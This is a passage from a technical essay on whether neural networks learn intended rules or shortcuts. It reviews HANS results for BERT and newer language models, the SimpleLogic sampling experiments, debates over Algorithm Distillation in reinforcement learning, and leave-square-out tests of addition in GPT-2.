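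Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked for the same habit without HANS. They took sentence pairs containing a suspected cue, had a language model edit the cue out while keeping the relation between the sentences, and measured how BERT's prediction changed. For 9 of the 10 cues they tested, removing the cue made BERT less likely to give the associated label. The results included the known biases for word overlap and negation. Because the method edits ordinary MNLI text, HANS's odd sentences can't explain the results. The method does depend on the edits preserving the meaning, which a second language model judged.

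People found HANS harder than MNLI too. In the first HANS study, 95 crowdworkers averaged 76%, compared with 92% for crowdworkers on MNLI in earlier research. The HANS average excludes another 105 people who missed at least one of ten easy control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers scored 75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments, so if the sentences confused them, the confusion didn't push them towards answering "entailment".

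### Training on the diagnostic examples

Another way to test the objection is to give the model some of the missing examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, train a model further on a few diagnostic items and then repeat both tests. If the model now does well on both, the original training data was probably at fault. If neither score changes, the weakness probably lies in the model. A drop on the ordinary test is harder to interpret, since the two datasets may conflict in some way.

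McCoy and colleagues had tried a larger addition, retraining the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs made from the same 30 templates as HANS. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI score didn't fall. Decomposable Attention still got only 26% of the misleading overlap pairs right, as expected of a model that ignores word order, and its MNLI score fell by six points. So BERT was capable of passing HANS but had lacked suitable training data.

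A perfect score after such training is weak evidence that BERT has learned entailment, because the new examples can teach a new shortcut. Liu and colleagues found this problem with a test of numerical reasoning. One of their models caught up completely after 100 examples, but three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on that test. Many hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and the answer was "neutral" for 95% of those items.

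McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 constructions and testing on those six. BERT sometimes did very well on the omitted constructions. It got 100% of subject-object swaps right, and its score on misleading pairs with prepositional phrases rose from 25% to 97%.

In other cases BERT had swapped one crude rule for another. When the passive examples in the added data were all entailments, it got 0% of the non-entailed passives right. When they were all non-entailments, it got 0% of the entailed passives right, although it had scored 100% on these before any extra training. It seems to have learned to give every passive premise the label that passives had in the added data.

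Something similar happened with clauses after words like "unless" and "because". "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" doesn't entail that the senators ran, but "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" does entail that the banker ran. When both kinds were left out of the added data, BERT got 100% of the "unless" kind right and 3% of the "because" kind. It was now answering "non-entailment" almost every time, so its average was still about 50%.

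Min and colleagues used far fewer examples. They swapped the subject and object in sentences from MNLI and added up to 1,215 of the resulting pairs to the training data. Mean accuracy on misleading overlap pairs rose from 28% to 73%, and MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Accuracy also rose on constructions that the new examples didn't contain, for instance from 33% to 83% on misleading pairs with relative clauses. Because so few examples could hardly have taught BERT English grammar from scratch, Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already had much of the knowledge and needed training examples that led it to apply that knowledge.

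Some of the gain may come from the model answering "non-entailment" more often, since accuracy fell on pairs where the overlap heuristic is right. Accuracy on misleading passives rose only from 1% to 13%, and Min and colleagues suspect that BERT hadn't learned enough about passives in pretraining.

### Newer language models

Newer large language models can attempt NLI from instructions alone, without fine-tuning on MNLI. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested several of them this way on samples from HANS. In each HANS column of the table, the first number is the percentage right when the heuristic gives the right answer, and the second is the percentage right when it doesn't.

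| Model | Ordinary MNLI pairs | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86 | 97 / 100 | 96 / 74 | 97 / 80 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76 | 81 / 98 | 89 / 49 | 78 / 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 49 | 54 / 96 | 58 / 74 | 49 / 76 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54 | 99 / 42 | 100 / 6 | 96 / 1 |

GPT-4 had no trouble with misleading overlap, but it made more mistakes when the subsequence and constituent heuristics gave the wrong answer. LLaMA2-Chat-13B performed much like BERT, while Mistral-7B tended to answer "non-entailment".

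When Yuan and colleagues asked LLaMA2-Chat-13B to reason step by step, its average over the six HANS scores still rounded to 57%, but its answers were very different. It now scored between 42% and 75% on every part, so it was no longer answering "entailment" nearly every time, and it did only slightly better than chance overall.

A system that scores high on HANS entailments and low on non-entailments isn't necessarily following a word-overlap rule. Every HANS hypothesis consists of words from its premise, so a system that answered "entailment" to everything, regardless of overlap, would show the same pattern. With a few worked examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B scored 100% on the entailments and 0% on the non-entailments. It also scored 36% on ordinary MNLI pairs, where the three labels were equally common, which is about what a system would get by always answering "entailment".

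GPT-4's good results could partly reflect exposure to HANS, which has been public since 2019. Madaan and colleagues found almost no HANS text in the training data of two models they built, but that is weak evidence about GPT-4. In the same study as GPT-4's HANS results, Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red" to ordinary MNLI hypotheses, and the model's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%. The addition doesn't change the logic, but it puts a negation in the hypothesis.

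Madaan and colleagues note that developers of large language models rarely report NLI scores, and no breakdown of HANS results seems to have appeared for the leading models of 2026. Researchers still use HANS to test smaller models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) gives a score of 52.3% for Google's Gemma 3 1B, which rose to 54.9% when some internal components that help the model track sentence structure were strengthened. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the two halves of HANS, so one can't tell whether the model was guessing or answering "entailment" nearly every time, or which habit the change weakened. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) separates the two halves and reports that a new training method improved the HANS scores of LLaMA and Qwen models, mostly on the non-entailment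 half.

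## Logical deduction: two ways of sampling the same problems

BERT's errors on HANS may have been due to its training data, since the sentence types in HANS were rare in MNLI. That explanation is much harder to apply to the results of Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They trained BERT on random logic problems from a precisely defined set, then tested it on problems sampled from the same set by a different method.

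### SimpleLogic

Zhang and colleagues call the set SimpleLogic. Each problem consists of some facts, some conditionals (if-then statements) and one query. The answer is "true" if the query follows from the facts and conditionals, and "false" if it doesn't. This is a cut-down version of one of their problems:

- Facts: Alice is lonely. Alice is tender.
- Conditionals: If lonely, then tame. If tame, then friendly. If friendly, then dull. If friendly and mean, then helpless.
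- Query: Is Alice dull?

The rule to learn is the mapping from each problem to its correct answer. Forward chaining is one algorithm that computes this mapping. In each round, it finds the conditionals whose conditions are all on the list of facts and adds their conclusions to the list. Here the first round adds "tame", the second "friendly" and the third "dull", so the answer is "true" and the problem has a reasoning depth of 3. If the query were "Is Alice helpless?", the answer would be "false", because nothing establishes that Alice is mean.

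Full problems are much longer. Each uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150 and up to four conditionals per adjective, so a problem can have as many as 120 conditionals. Each conditional has one to three conditions, and depth runs from 0 (the query is already a fact) to 6. The sentences follow a fixed template and the adjectives' meanings don't matter, so the problems require no knowledge of the world.

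### A BERT that solves every problem

Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT is large enough to solve SimpleLogic, so the network's size would not explain a failure. They set its internal numbers by hand, without training, so that it carries out forward chaining. The first layer converts the text into a standard format. Each later layer performs one round, and the last one also checks the query. With this construction, a BERT with n layers can handle n − 2 steps, so the usual 12-layer version can handle up to 10, more than the 6 that SimpleLogic requires.

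Each round has two parts. First, every condition in a conditional picks up a value from any matching fact or conclusion elsewhere in the problem. The value is between 0.8 and 1 if the network has already proved the condition, and between 0 and 0.2 if it hasn't. The layer then adds up the three values of each conditional to get s, and computes:

10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)]

If all three conditions are proved, s is at least 2.4 and the result is 1, so the conclusion counts as proved. If one condition is missing, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Conditionals with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true.

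This shows that BERT can represent the rule, but not that training would find it. Training may even lead away from it. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) cite a result by Guy Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors. He started a transformer with exactly correct values and found that further training on the same kind of problem could make it inexact. György and colleagues attribute this to the standard measure of error, because training to reduce it can keep changing a network even when all its answers are right.

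### Rule-Priority and Label-Priority

Choosing problems uniformly from the whole set would give a poor training set, since over 99.99% of them would have 30 adjectives and 120 conditionals. Zhang and colleagues used two methods instead. In Rule-Priority, they first pick how many adjectives, facts and conditionals a problem will have, fill these in at random, choose a query, and work out its answer by forward chaining. In Label-Priority, they first decide at random which adjectives will be true, then generate facts and conditionals that fit.

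According to Zhang and colleagues, each method has some chance of producing any problem in SimpleLogic. This is easy to see for Rule-Priority, but the published steps for Label-Priority seem to exclude some problems. They arrange the adjectives in layers, with at most half as many layers as adjectives, and link each true adjective directly to the layer below. They therefore could not produce a problem with five adjectives and a four-step proof. Training on Rule-Priority and testing on Label-Priority is the cleaner test, because Rule-Priority could have produced every test problem.

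For each method, they generated 80,000 problems at each depth, or 560,000 in total, and split them into training and test sets. They also trained BERT on a mixture of the two and tested it on LP\*, a slight variant of Label-Priority in which queries tend to have more alternative proofs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each depth, with RP for Rule-Priority and LP for Label-Priority. Each column heading lists the training problems first and the test problems second.

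| Depth | RP → RP | RP → LP | LP → LP | LP → RP | Mixture → mixture | Mixture → LP\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
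| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

BERT did very well whenever the training and test problems came from the same method. When it was trained on Rule-Priority and tested on Label-Priority, its accuracy at depth 6 dropped to 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The same network averaged about 99% on Rule-Priority and 88% on Label-Priority across the seven depths. Someone who saw only those averages might think it had a mild weakness and miss that it was close to guessing on the longest proofs.

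### Why the number of conditionals predicts the answer

Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to "statistical features", simple properties of a problem that correlate with its answer, such as the number of conditionals. In Rule-Priority problems, 49.9% of queries are true when there are 38 conditionals, and 92.7% are true when there are 80. A system that always answered "true" to problems with 80 conditionals would therefore be right more than 90% of the time without doing any logic.

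The link between the number of conditionals and the answer comes from logic itself, whereas the link between word overlap and entailment in MNLI probably came from the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. Adding a conditional to a problem can make new conclusions provable but can never make a provable conclusion unprovable. So if the adjectives and facts are held fixed, a random query tends to become more likely to be true as random conditionals are added. Zhang and colleagues found this tendency in Rule-Priority, Label-Priority and uniform samples. The exact relationship differed between the samples, so a network that had learned it from one would make mistakes on another.

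To test whether BERT used this feature, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of Rule-Priority in which, for every number of conditionals up to 80, half the queries were true. The BERT trained on ordinary Rule-Priority scored 88.3% on these problems at depth 6, down from 95.5%. They conclude that it was using the number of conditionals. It probably was, but balancing one feature also changes others correlated with it, so the network may have relied partly on those. It also can't have relied on the number alone, because the number doesn't help with problems that have about 38 conditionals.

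Training on the balanced problems raised accuracy on Label-Priority at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, which still leaves nearly a third of the answers wrong. The data still contained other features that predict the answer. One is the number of facts, for the same reason as the number of conditionals. Another is the average length of the conditionals, since a conditional with three conditions is harder to satisfy than one with a single condition.

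Removing several features at once quickly becomes expensive. If a share p of problems with some feature are true, and p is above one half, a balanced set can keep all the false ones but only an equal number of true ones. The researchers then need to generate this many times more problems than they keep:

1 / (2 × (1 − p))

Of the Rule-Priority problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "true". This rises to 97.5% if the average length also falls in a narrow range, and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 conditionals. Balancing true and false answers in these three groups takes roughly 5, 20 and 56 times as many problems, respectively. Zhang and colleagues had already needed ten times as many, or 5.6 million, to balance for the number of conditionals alone, and only up to 80 conditionals.

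*RobustLR* (2022), another logic test set, uses a modified form of Label-Priority and adds negation, which lets its designers control the balance between true and false answers. To control the share of a third answer, "unknown", they had to generate extra problems and discard lopsided ones.

BERT's training method could produce every problem, but György and colleagues show why this does little to guarantee that a model learns the rule. For example, the rules "the first number is greater than the second" and "the first number is greater than or equal to the second" disagree only when the numbers are equal. Two random 30-bit numbers are equal with probability q = 1/2^30, or about one in a billion. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than 1/(2q) random examples, here about 540 million, any learner has at least a one in four chance of failing to identify one of the two rules, because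 the examples may not include any equal pairs.

### What a failure on the second sample shows

Whether a query follows from some facts and conditionals doesn't depend on the method used to sample the problem. A system that had learned to determine this should therefore do well on both samples. BERT didn't do well on both in the cross-tests, so Zhang and colleagues infer that it hadn't learned to work out what follows.

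The BERT trained on Label-Priority got 99.0% of Label-Priority problems right at depth 6, so even if these problems are harder than Rule-Priority problems at the same depth, they were not too hard for a network of that size. The same network did worst on Rule-Priority problems at depth 2, with 53.0%, and improved to 69.2% at depth 6. Random errors in following the right procedure don't explain this pattern, because they should lower accuracy on longer proofs.

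Changing the sampling method can therefore reveal a rival rule without anyone having to guess it beforehand. McCoy and colleagues, by contrast, had to think of word overlap before they could build HANS. A second sample is likely to expose any rival rule that depends on the statistics of the first. But a drop in accuracy doesn't identify the rival rule, and a good result on the second sample is weak evidence for the intended one. The BERT trained on both samples did well on both, but scored 55.2% on LP\* at depth 6.

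BERT may still have learned the rule for short proofs, since the network trained on Rule-Priority scored at least 99.3% on both samples up to depth 2. The cross-tests don't rule this out, but the network trained on the mixture scored only 92.5% on LP\* at depth 2, which suggests that even success on short proofs can depend on the sample. This narrower claim would also be hard to use, because the depth of a logic problem becomes clear only after solving it, whereas anyone can quickly find the longest carry in a sum.

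Another fair objection is that Zhang and colleagues trained only one size of BERT, and only on the problems and their final answers. They say their conclusion extends naturally to other neural networks, but these experiments can't show that. Their tables also give one figure for each combination of training and test set, with no spread across seeds, and seeds made a large difference on HANS.

Saparov and colleagues (2024) later got a more encouraging result with a different training set. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, they trained small transformers on a simpler kind of proof, in which each conditional has one condition. The query was always provable and the network had to give the next step of the proof, so there was no yes-or-no answer to guess from the number of conditionals. They also designed the training problems to make other shortcuts useless and to include long searches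 as often as short ones.

Saparov and colleagues found that a six-layer network trained this way was nearly perfect on problems from all three of their problem generators, while one trained on simple random problems did badly on long searches. They then examined the successful networks' internal computation and found that these networks used a genuine search procedure on almost all the problems checked. This is evidence that transformers can learn deduction from examples. But the networks became less likely to learn the task as the problems grew, and making the networks larger didn't help.

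### Models that write out their steps

Zhang's BERT had to answer directly. György and colleagues instead trained a 10-layer transformer to write out each round of forward chaining before answering. They trained it on continuously generated Rule-Priority problems and tested it on 2,048 problems from each sampling method. It scored 100% on Rule-Priority and 99.9% on Label-Priority, or about two mistakes. The same kind of network did much worse on both when it had to answer directly.

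Writing out the steps makes the task easier to learn, because the network only has to apply the conditionals once before writing down the result, instead of doing several rounds internally. The near-perfect transfer is good evidence that this network learned something close to forward chaining. But György and colleagues stress that it was not exact, and their problems were smaller than Zhang's, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 conditionals.

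Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained similar models to write out forward chaining, then replaced some of the names in the problems with symbols that had never appeared in training. The standard transformer failed even when only the query was replaced. It had learned never to write these symbols, so it left the new one out of its reasoning or used a familiar name instead.

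When every name was new, the network could also hardly tell the names apart. A transformer represents each symbol as a list of numbers, and during training the lists for the unused symbols had become almost identical. Lazić and colleagues got good results by keeping these lists fixed or regularly resetting them, especially when they also added a component that copies symbols from the problem and trained on a wide variety of names. The choice of name makes no difference in logic, so the standard network had at best learned forward chaining for the names in its training data. Unseen symbols are a fair test of this, because the repaired networks show that the limit came from the design and training, not from the logic.

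The order of the statements makes no logical difference either. Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that shuffling the statements could lower language models' accuracy on deduction problems by over 30%. The models did best when the statements appeared in the order the proof uses them.

Reasoning models, which write long chains of steps before answering, have done better on some related problems. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested several language models on 3-SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of constraints, or to report that none exist. In 3-SAT, the number of constraints per variable is a statistical feature much like the number of conditionals. Adding constraints can never make an unsolvable problem solvable, and random problems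 usually have a solution below about 4.27 constraints per variable and usually don't above it.

Near that ratio, where the ratio gives no hint of the answer, the ordinary language models' accuracy fell to about 10%. This suggests they may have relied on the ratio elsewhere but doesn't prove it, because conventional solving programs also take longest on these problems. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did far better there, though it often failed to find solutions that existed. On Horn-SAT, an easier class that includes conditionals like those in SimpleLogic, R1 was nearly perfect, and its accuracy didn't drop where the statistical hint disappeared.

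Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, reported less favourable results for reasoning models, including R1 and OpenAI's o1. On most of their generated tasks, accuracy fell as the problems became longer, even though the kind of reasoning stayed the same. Some failures came from single slips in long calculations. Others occurred when the models answered logic questions by quickly eliminating options instead of working through the formulas, a shortcut that works only on small problems. Malek and colleagues usually averaged over just 20 problems per setting and didn't compare two ways of sampling the same problems, so their results distinguish slips from a wrong rule less clearly than Zhang's cross-tests do.

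## Learning to learn: a rising reward curve and a simpler explanation

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards that depend on what it does. A learning algorithm uses those rewards to adjust the agent so that it earns more over repeated attempts, called episodes. Laskin, Wang and colleagues claimed in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) that a transformer can learn such an algorithm from records of other agents learning. Unlike addition and deduction, which take a question to its answer, what the transformer is supposed to have learned here is a way of getting better at new tasks.

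### Copying the histories of other agents

Algorithm Distillation starts with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Laskin and colleagues ran one separately on many tasks and saved everything each agent saw, did and earned, from its clumsy first episodes to its competent last ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each agent's next action from the preceding part of its history. The training minimises this quantity, summed over every step of every saved history:

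−log P(the action the agent took, given its history so far and what it sees now)

The researchers tested the transformer on a new task, with its internal numbers frozen and no history to read. It took the actions it predicted, and the resulting observations and rewards were added to the record it read next. Its context was the part of the record it could read at one time, and the oldest entries dropped out when the context was full. The reward per episode rose as the transformer kept playing. Since its internal numbers were fixed, the improvement had to come from the context.

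Laskin and colleagues attribute the rising reward curve to the improvement in the training histories. Because a learning agent improves over time, predicting its next actions accurately means playing slightly better than the episodes in the context. If the transformer does this on a new task, and its own better episodes are then added to the context, it should keep improving. On this account, it has learned the improvement step itself, and therefore a reinforcement learning algorithm.

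Their main evidence is reward curves, each averaged over five training seeds with 20 test runs per seed. Reward rose in every navigation environment they tried, and with less experience than the original algorithm needed. For comparison, they tested Expert Distillation, which uses the same kind of transformer and equally long contexts but trains only on agents that have already mastered their tasks. Expert Distillation's reward stayed flat or fell in most environments. A long context was therefore not enough to produce the improvement, and the training data also had to show agents learning.

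### The Dark Room

The simplest environment is the Dark Room, a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal on one square. The agent observes its coordinates. It starts each episode at the centre and has 20 steps. At each step, it can move one square or stay put, and it gets a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The goal doesn't move between episodes, so a "new task" is just a new goal square, and there are only 81 of them.

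One critic of the paper argued that a much simpler rule would do well here: if the context contains an episode that ended in reward, go to where it ended, and otherwise wander. The critic strongly suspected that the transformer had learned roughly this.

Such a rule would also make the average reward rise. In the first episode the context is empty, so the agent wanders. By a rough calculation, 20 random moves from the centre cover about a dozen of the 81 squares, which gives about a 15% chance of finding a randomly placed goal. If the agent misses, it wanders again in the next episode. Once it finds the goal and stays there, the location is in its context. It can then go straight to the goal in the next episode with at least 12 steps to spare, since even a corner is only eight moves from the centre. That episode also ends in reward, which keeps the location in the context for the next episode.

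If every wandering episode had the same 15% chance of success, the share of runs that reach the goal in episode k would be:

1 − 0.85^k

This gives 15% in the first episode, 56% in the fifth, 80% in the tenth and 96% in the twentieth. In practice, corner goals would take longer to find, which would stretch out the end of the curve. In any single run, the agent goes from wandering to nearly perfect play in one episode. But the jump comes at different times in different runs, so an average over 100 runs rises smoothly and looks like gradual learning.

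A rising curve is therefore about as probable under the critic's rule as under a general learning algorithm, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The transformer's speed doesn't help much to distinguish them either, because an agent that remembers the goal needs only one success, while an ordinary algorithm adjusts its agent in many small steps. Laskin and colleagues explain the speed differently. Their original algorithm pooled the experience of up to 100 copies of an agent running in parallel, but the transformer learned from each copy's record separately. They also got a faster learner by training on every tenth episode of a single agent's history. Both results would be expected if the transformer copies the improvement, but the critic's rule would be fast in either case.

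Improvement began to appear when the context was about as long as one episode, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes. This doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because a general algorithm and an agent that remembers where it last found the goal both need a record of earlier attempts.

Another experiment suggests that the critic's rule is too simple as stated. Laskin and colleagues filled the transformer's context with episodes from a partly trained agent before letting it play. The transformer improved on that agent's play until it was nearly optimal, and it did so faster when the agent was better. If it were following the rule as stated, it should play almost perfectly as soon as its context includes one rewarded episode, however bad the others are. The critic allowed for a correction, in which the transformer plays less competently the more its context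 looks like a beginner's record. This may well explain the result, but it also makes the rival explanation more like the original claim, since the transformer would now be estimating how good the recent play was and continuing from there.

### Why the expert-trained model failed

The failure of Expert Distillation, the model trained on expert behaviour, is the best evidence that training a transformer on learning histories has a special effect. Laskin and colleagues say it failed because a new task requires exploration, and experts that already know where the goal is don't explore.

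The critic agreed that the model failed to explore but didn't think this supported the stronger claim. Every episode in the expert data ends in reward, so the model never has a chance to learn that it should act differently after a failure. The critic guessed that the model picks some goal position from its training data and keeps walking there, whether or not it gets a reward.

Learning histories contain both failures and successes, so a transformer trained on them could learn to wander until it finds a reward and then go back to it, or it could learn a reinforcement learning algorithm. The comparison shows that the histories matter, but not which of these the transformer learned. The critic suspected that even its exploration only imitated an incompetent beginner.

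### Harder rooms and different tasks

The critic inferred the rule from the structure of the task and never tested whether the transformer had learned it. As one reader replied, some real distillation of the algorithm may also have occurred. Another reader pointed to the paper's Watermaze, a three-dimensional environment that seems much harder than the Dark Room.

In the Watermaze, the agent sees only images from its own point of view and has to find a hidden platform that can be anywhere in a continuous space. It has to recognise places from coloured patterns on the walls, which makes returning to the goal much harder, but the platform still stays in the same place between episodes. An agent that could find its way back to a remembered place would not need a more general way of learning.

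In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, and it gets one reward for each. There are 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of key and door positions. The transformer saw fewer than 2,000 of them in training and was close to optimal when tested on combinations that were mostly new. It therefore can't have memorised a route for every combination, but it could have learned a slightly longer version of the critic's rule, which is to go where the first reward came from and then where the second did.

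Laskin and colleagues also varied the number of Key-to-Door tasks in training. Transformers that trained on 18 or fewer didn't improve on test tasks. Those that trained on 37 to 151 improved a little, and those that trained on 1,212 or 2,424 improved the most. So variety within a family of tasks matters a great deal, but we can't tell from this how far the learned skill extends outside the family.

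One test did go outside the training distribution. It used a bandit, a game in which the agent repeatedly chooses among ten arms and learns which ones give rewards. In training, the reward was under an odd-numbered arm 95% of the time, and at test it was under an even-numbered arm 95% of the time. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, the standard bandit algorithm that had produced its training data, while the expert-trained model did poorly. This is a good test for ruling out a fixed preference for odd arms. But a model could also pass it by trying arms and staying with those that give rewards, which is a kind of learning algorithm for bandits, though a very simple one.

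The critic would count it as strong evidence for a reasonably general algorithm if a transformer trained only on Dark Room histories improved, from its context alone, on a clearly different task such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. Laskin and colleagues trained their Key-to-Door transformer on Key-to-Door histories, so its result does not meet this test.

A smaller test could also separate the explanations by putting two goals in the Dark Room, one that gives reward on 20% of visits and another that gives it on 90%. An agent following the critic's rule would tend to settle at whichever goal it found first, while a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps exploring should come to prefer the better one. If the agent came to prefer the better goal, that would be good evidence against the simple rule, but a failure would be hard to interpret because the training histories never contained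 two goals. Laskin and colleagues report no such test.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "algorithm". Laskin and colleagues formally define it as a way of choosing actions that depends on a long history. The critic's rule fits this definition, so the paper's claim could be true in that sense even if the critic is right. Many people took the paper to mean that the transformer has a general method for learning new tasks, but the reward curves don't support this stronger reading.

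### Later tests on more varied tasks

That stronger reading has since become common. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) considers networks that improve on a new task as their context grows, and says the "only plausible hypothesis" is that they run some reinforcement learning algorithm internally. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes much the same inference. But the critic's rule is also a plausible hypothesis, at least for the Dark Room.

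Transformers can certainly run a real reinforcement learning algorithm. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, studied SARSA, a textbook algorithm that keeps an estimate q of the future reward from each action in each situation. In its simplest form, it updates the estimate after every step like this:

new q(s, a) = q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)]

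Here r is the reward just received for action a in situation s, and q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the next situation and action. The size of the correction is set by α, and the weight of future reward by γ. An agent that uses SARSA can learn that one goal gives more reward than another, which isn't possible with the critic's rule.

Liang and Lai proved that a one-layer transformer of a simplified type can compute this update exactly. They then trained such transformers on small random environments. The trained models had the internal structure that the proof predicted, and on new environments they closely followed SARSA and earned nearly the best possible rewards. This is much stronger evidence of a learned algorithm than a reward curve. But SARSA's own updates were the training target, and the transformer received the current estimates as part of its input. As with Zhang's hand-built BERT,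 showing that a network can carry out the procedure doesn't show that another kind of training would find it, such as Laskin's, in which transformers only had to predict actions.

*XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) tests Algorithm Distillation on much more varied tasks. Its grid worlds contain objects and hidden rules. For example, when the agent puts two objects side by side, they may vanish and a new one appear. The objects start each episode in random places, so returning to the last rewarded square would not help much.

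A transformer trained on the simpler of their two datasets raised its average reward on 1,024 new tasks from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes. The ordinary agents that supplied the training data had reached 0.915 on their own tasks. The rise is some evidence that Algorithm Distillation can teach more than a fixed location, but the simpler dataset has goals and no hidden rules, so "go back to the same kind of object" might be enough to produce it. With hidden rules, a transformer trained on nearly 29,000 tasks did well on the easy ones but struggled as the chains of rules got longer, even on tasks from its own training set.

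*Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) used 87 control tasks, mostly with simulated robots. Its model improved over repeated episodes on the training tasks until it was close to expert level. It also adapted to unannounced changes in gravity or the thickness of the surrounding fluid. On entirely new tasks it usually performed poorly. In the paper's examples, it reached 47% of expert performance at unlocking a door and 31% at opening one inward, but it was no better than random at picking an object from a bin and worse than random with a kettle.

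Polubarov and colleagues made the training histories for Vintix by adding random noise to the actions of expert agents and gradually reducing it, so performance rose over each history even though the agents weren't learning. The trained model's reward still rose when it played. A model can therefore produce a rising reward curve without being trained on histories from a learning algorithm.

The results for Vintix fit a broader rival explanation, that a model uses its context to identify which familiar task it faces and then acts as it learned to act on that task. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) similarly describes its own method as extracting task information from the context. In small diagnostic experiments, *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) found that extra history from the same task helped a model, while equally long history from unrelated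 tasks didn't. This supports the idea that the model uses the context to identify the task, but a general learning algorithm would also need relevant history.

A larger successor did better on new tasks. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 209 tasks in ten domains and held back 46 others from the same domains. With its context filled with expert demonstrations, the model reached between 78% and 102% of expert performance on the held-back tasks in four of the domains. That is impressive generalisation, but it measures how well the model follows examples, and the dispute over Algorithm Distillation is about a model learning from its own trial and error.

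*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) has the design closest to the critic's test. It trains a language model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and tests it on different ones, including Mastermind and a maze. Improvement over episodes of the new games would be hard to explain by a trick specific to one family of tasks. But the model may already know how to play Mastermind from its pretraining text, so the test would also need to show that the model's improvement depends on the rewards.

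In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of check on ordinary language models. The models tried programming problems and simulated science tasks repeatedly, with their earlier attempts and scores in the context. In some runs the researchers reversed the scores, so that the worst attempts looked best. In others they used random scores or none. If the models were learning from reward, reversed scores should have made them worse. But performance still rose well above that of a model with no context, and all the curves looked much like the one with true scores.

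They also compared six models on programming problems while holding the earlier attempts fixed. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 147 improved with the true scores in the context, but only 14 of those did better with true scores than with both random and reversed ones. The scores had a small effect. With true scores, one model was slightly more likely to copy its best earlier attempt and slightly less likely to copy its worst. Mostly, though, seeing attempts at the same problem was enough for a model to improve, and scrambled attempts worked about as well as real ones.

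These were general language models that hadn't been trained on learning histories, so the results don't show what Laskin's transformers learned. Reversing the rewards wouldn't settle the Dark Room dispute either, because the critic's rule also depends on the rewards. An agent following that rule would go wrong just as a reinforcement learning algorithm would.

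## Addition in language models: removing nearby examples and renaming the digits

The language models that Kwon and colleagues tested improved mostly because they had access to earlier attempts at the same problem. A language model might also add by relying on similar sums it was trained on, just as someone who remembers that 41 + 42 is 83 can make a good guess at 41 + 43 without knowing how to add. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* by removing similar sums from the training data.

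### A hole in the addition table

There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Hu and colleagues set aside the 441 sums in which both numbers are from 40 to 60, fine-tuned GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) on the rest, and tested it on the missing square, a method they call leave-square-out. For comparison, they trained the same model on a random 70% of the sums and tested it on the other 30%.

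After the random split, GPT-2 got 100% of the test sums right. After leave-square-out, it handled sums near the edge of the square easily but failed in the middle. A shortage of data can't explain this, because leave-square-out kept over 95% of the sums for training. Similar failures appeared when the researchers moved the square, used larger models such as Llama-2-7B, or switched to other tasks, such as addition in base 9. But when they shrank the square to numbers from 45 to 55, GPT-2 got every sum in it right.

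Hu and colleagues conclude that the models use "case-based reasoning", which depends on training examples close to the question. If a model used "rule-based reasoning", its accuracy should hardly depend on which sums it trained on, as long as they included everything it needed to learn the rule. GPT-2 learned something like Kripke's quus, except that it departs from addition inside a square rather than past a threshold.

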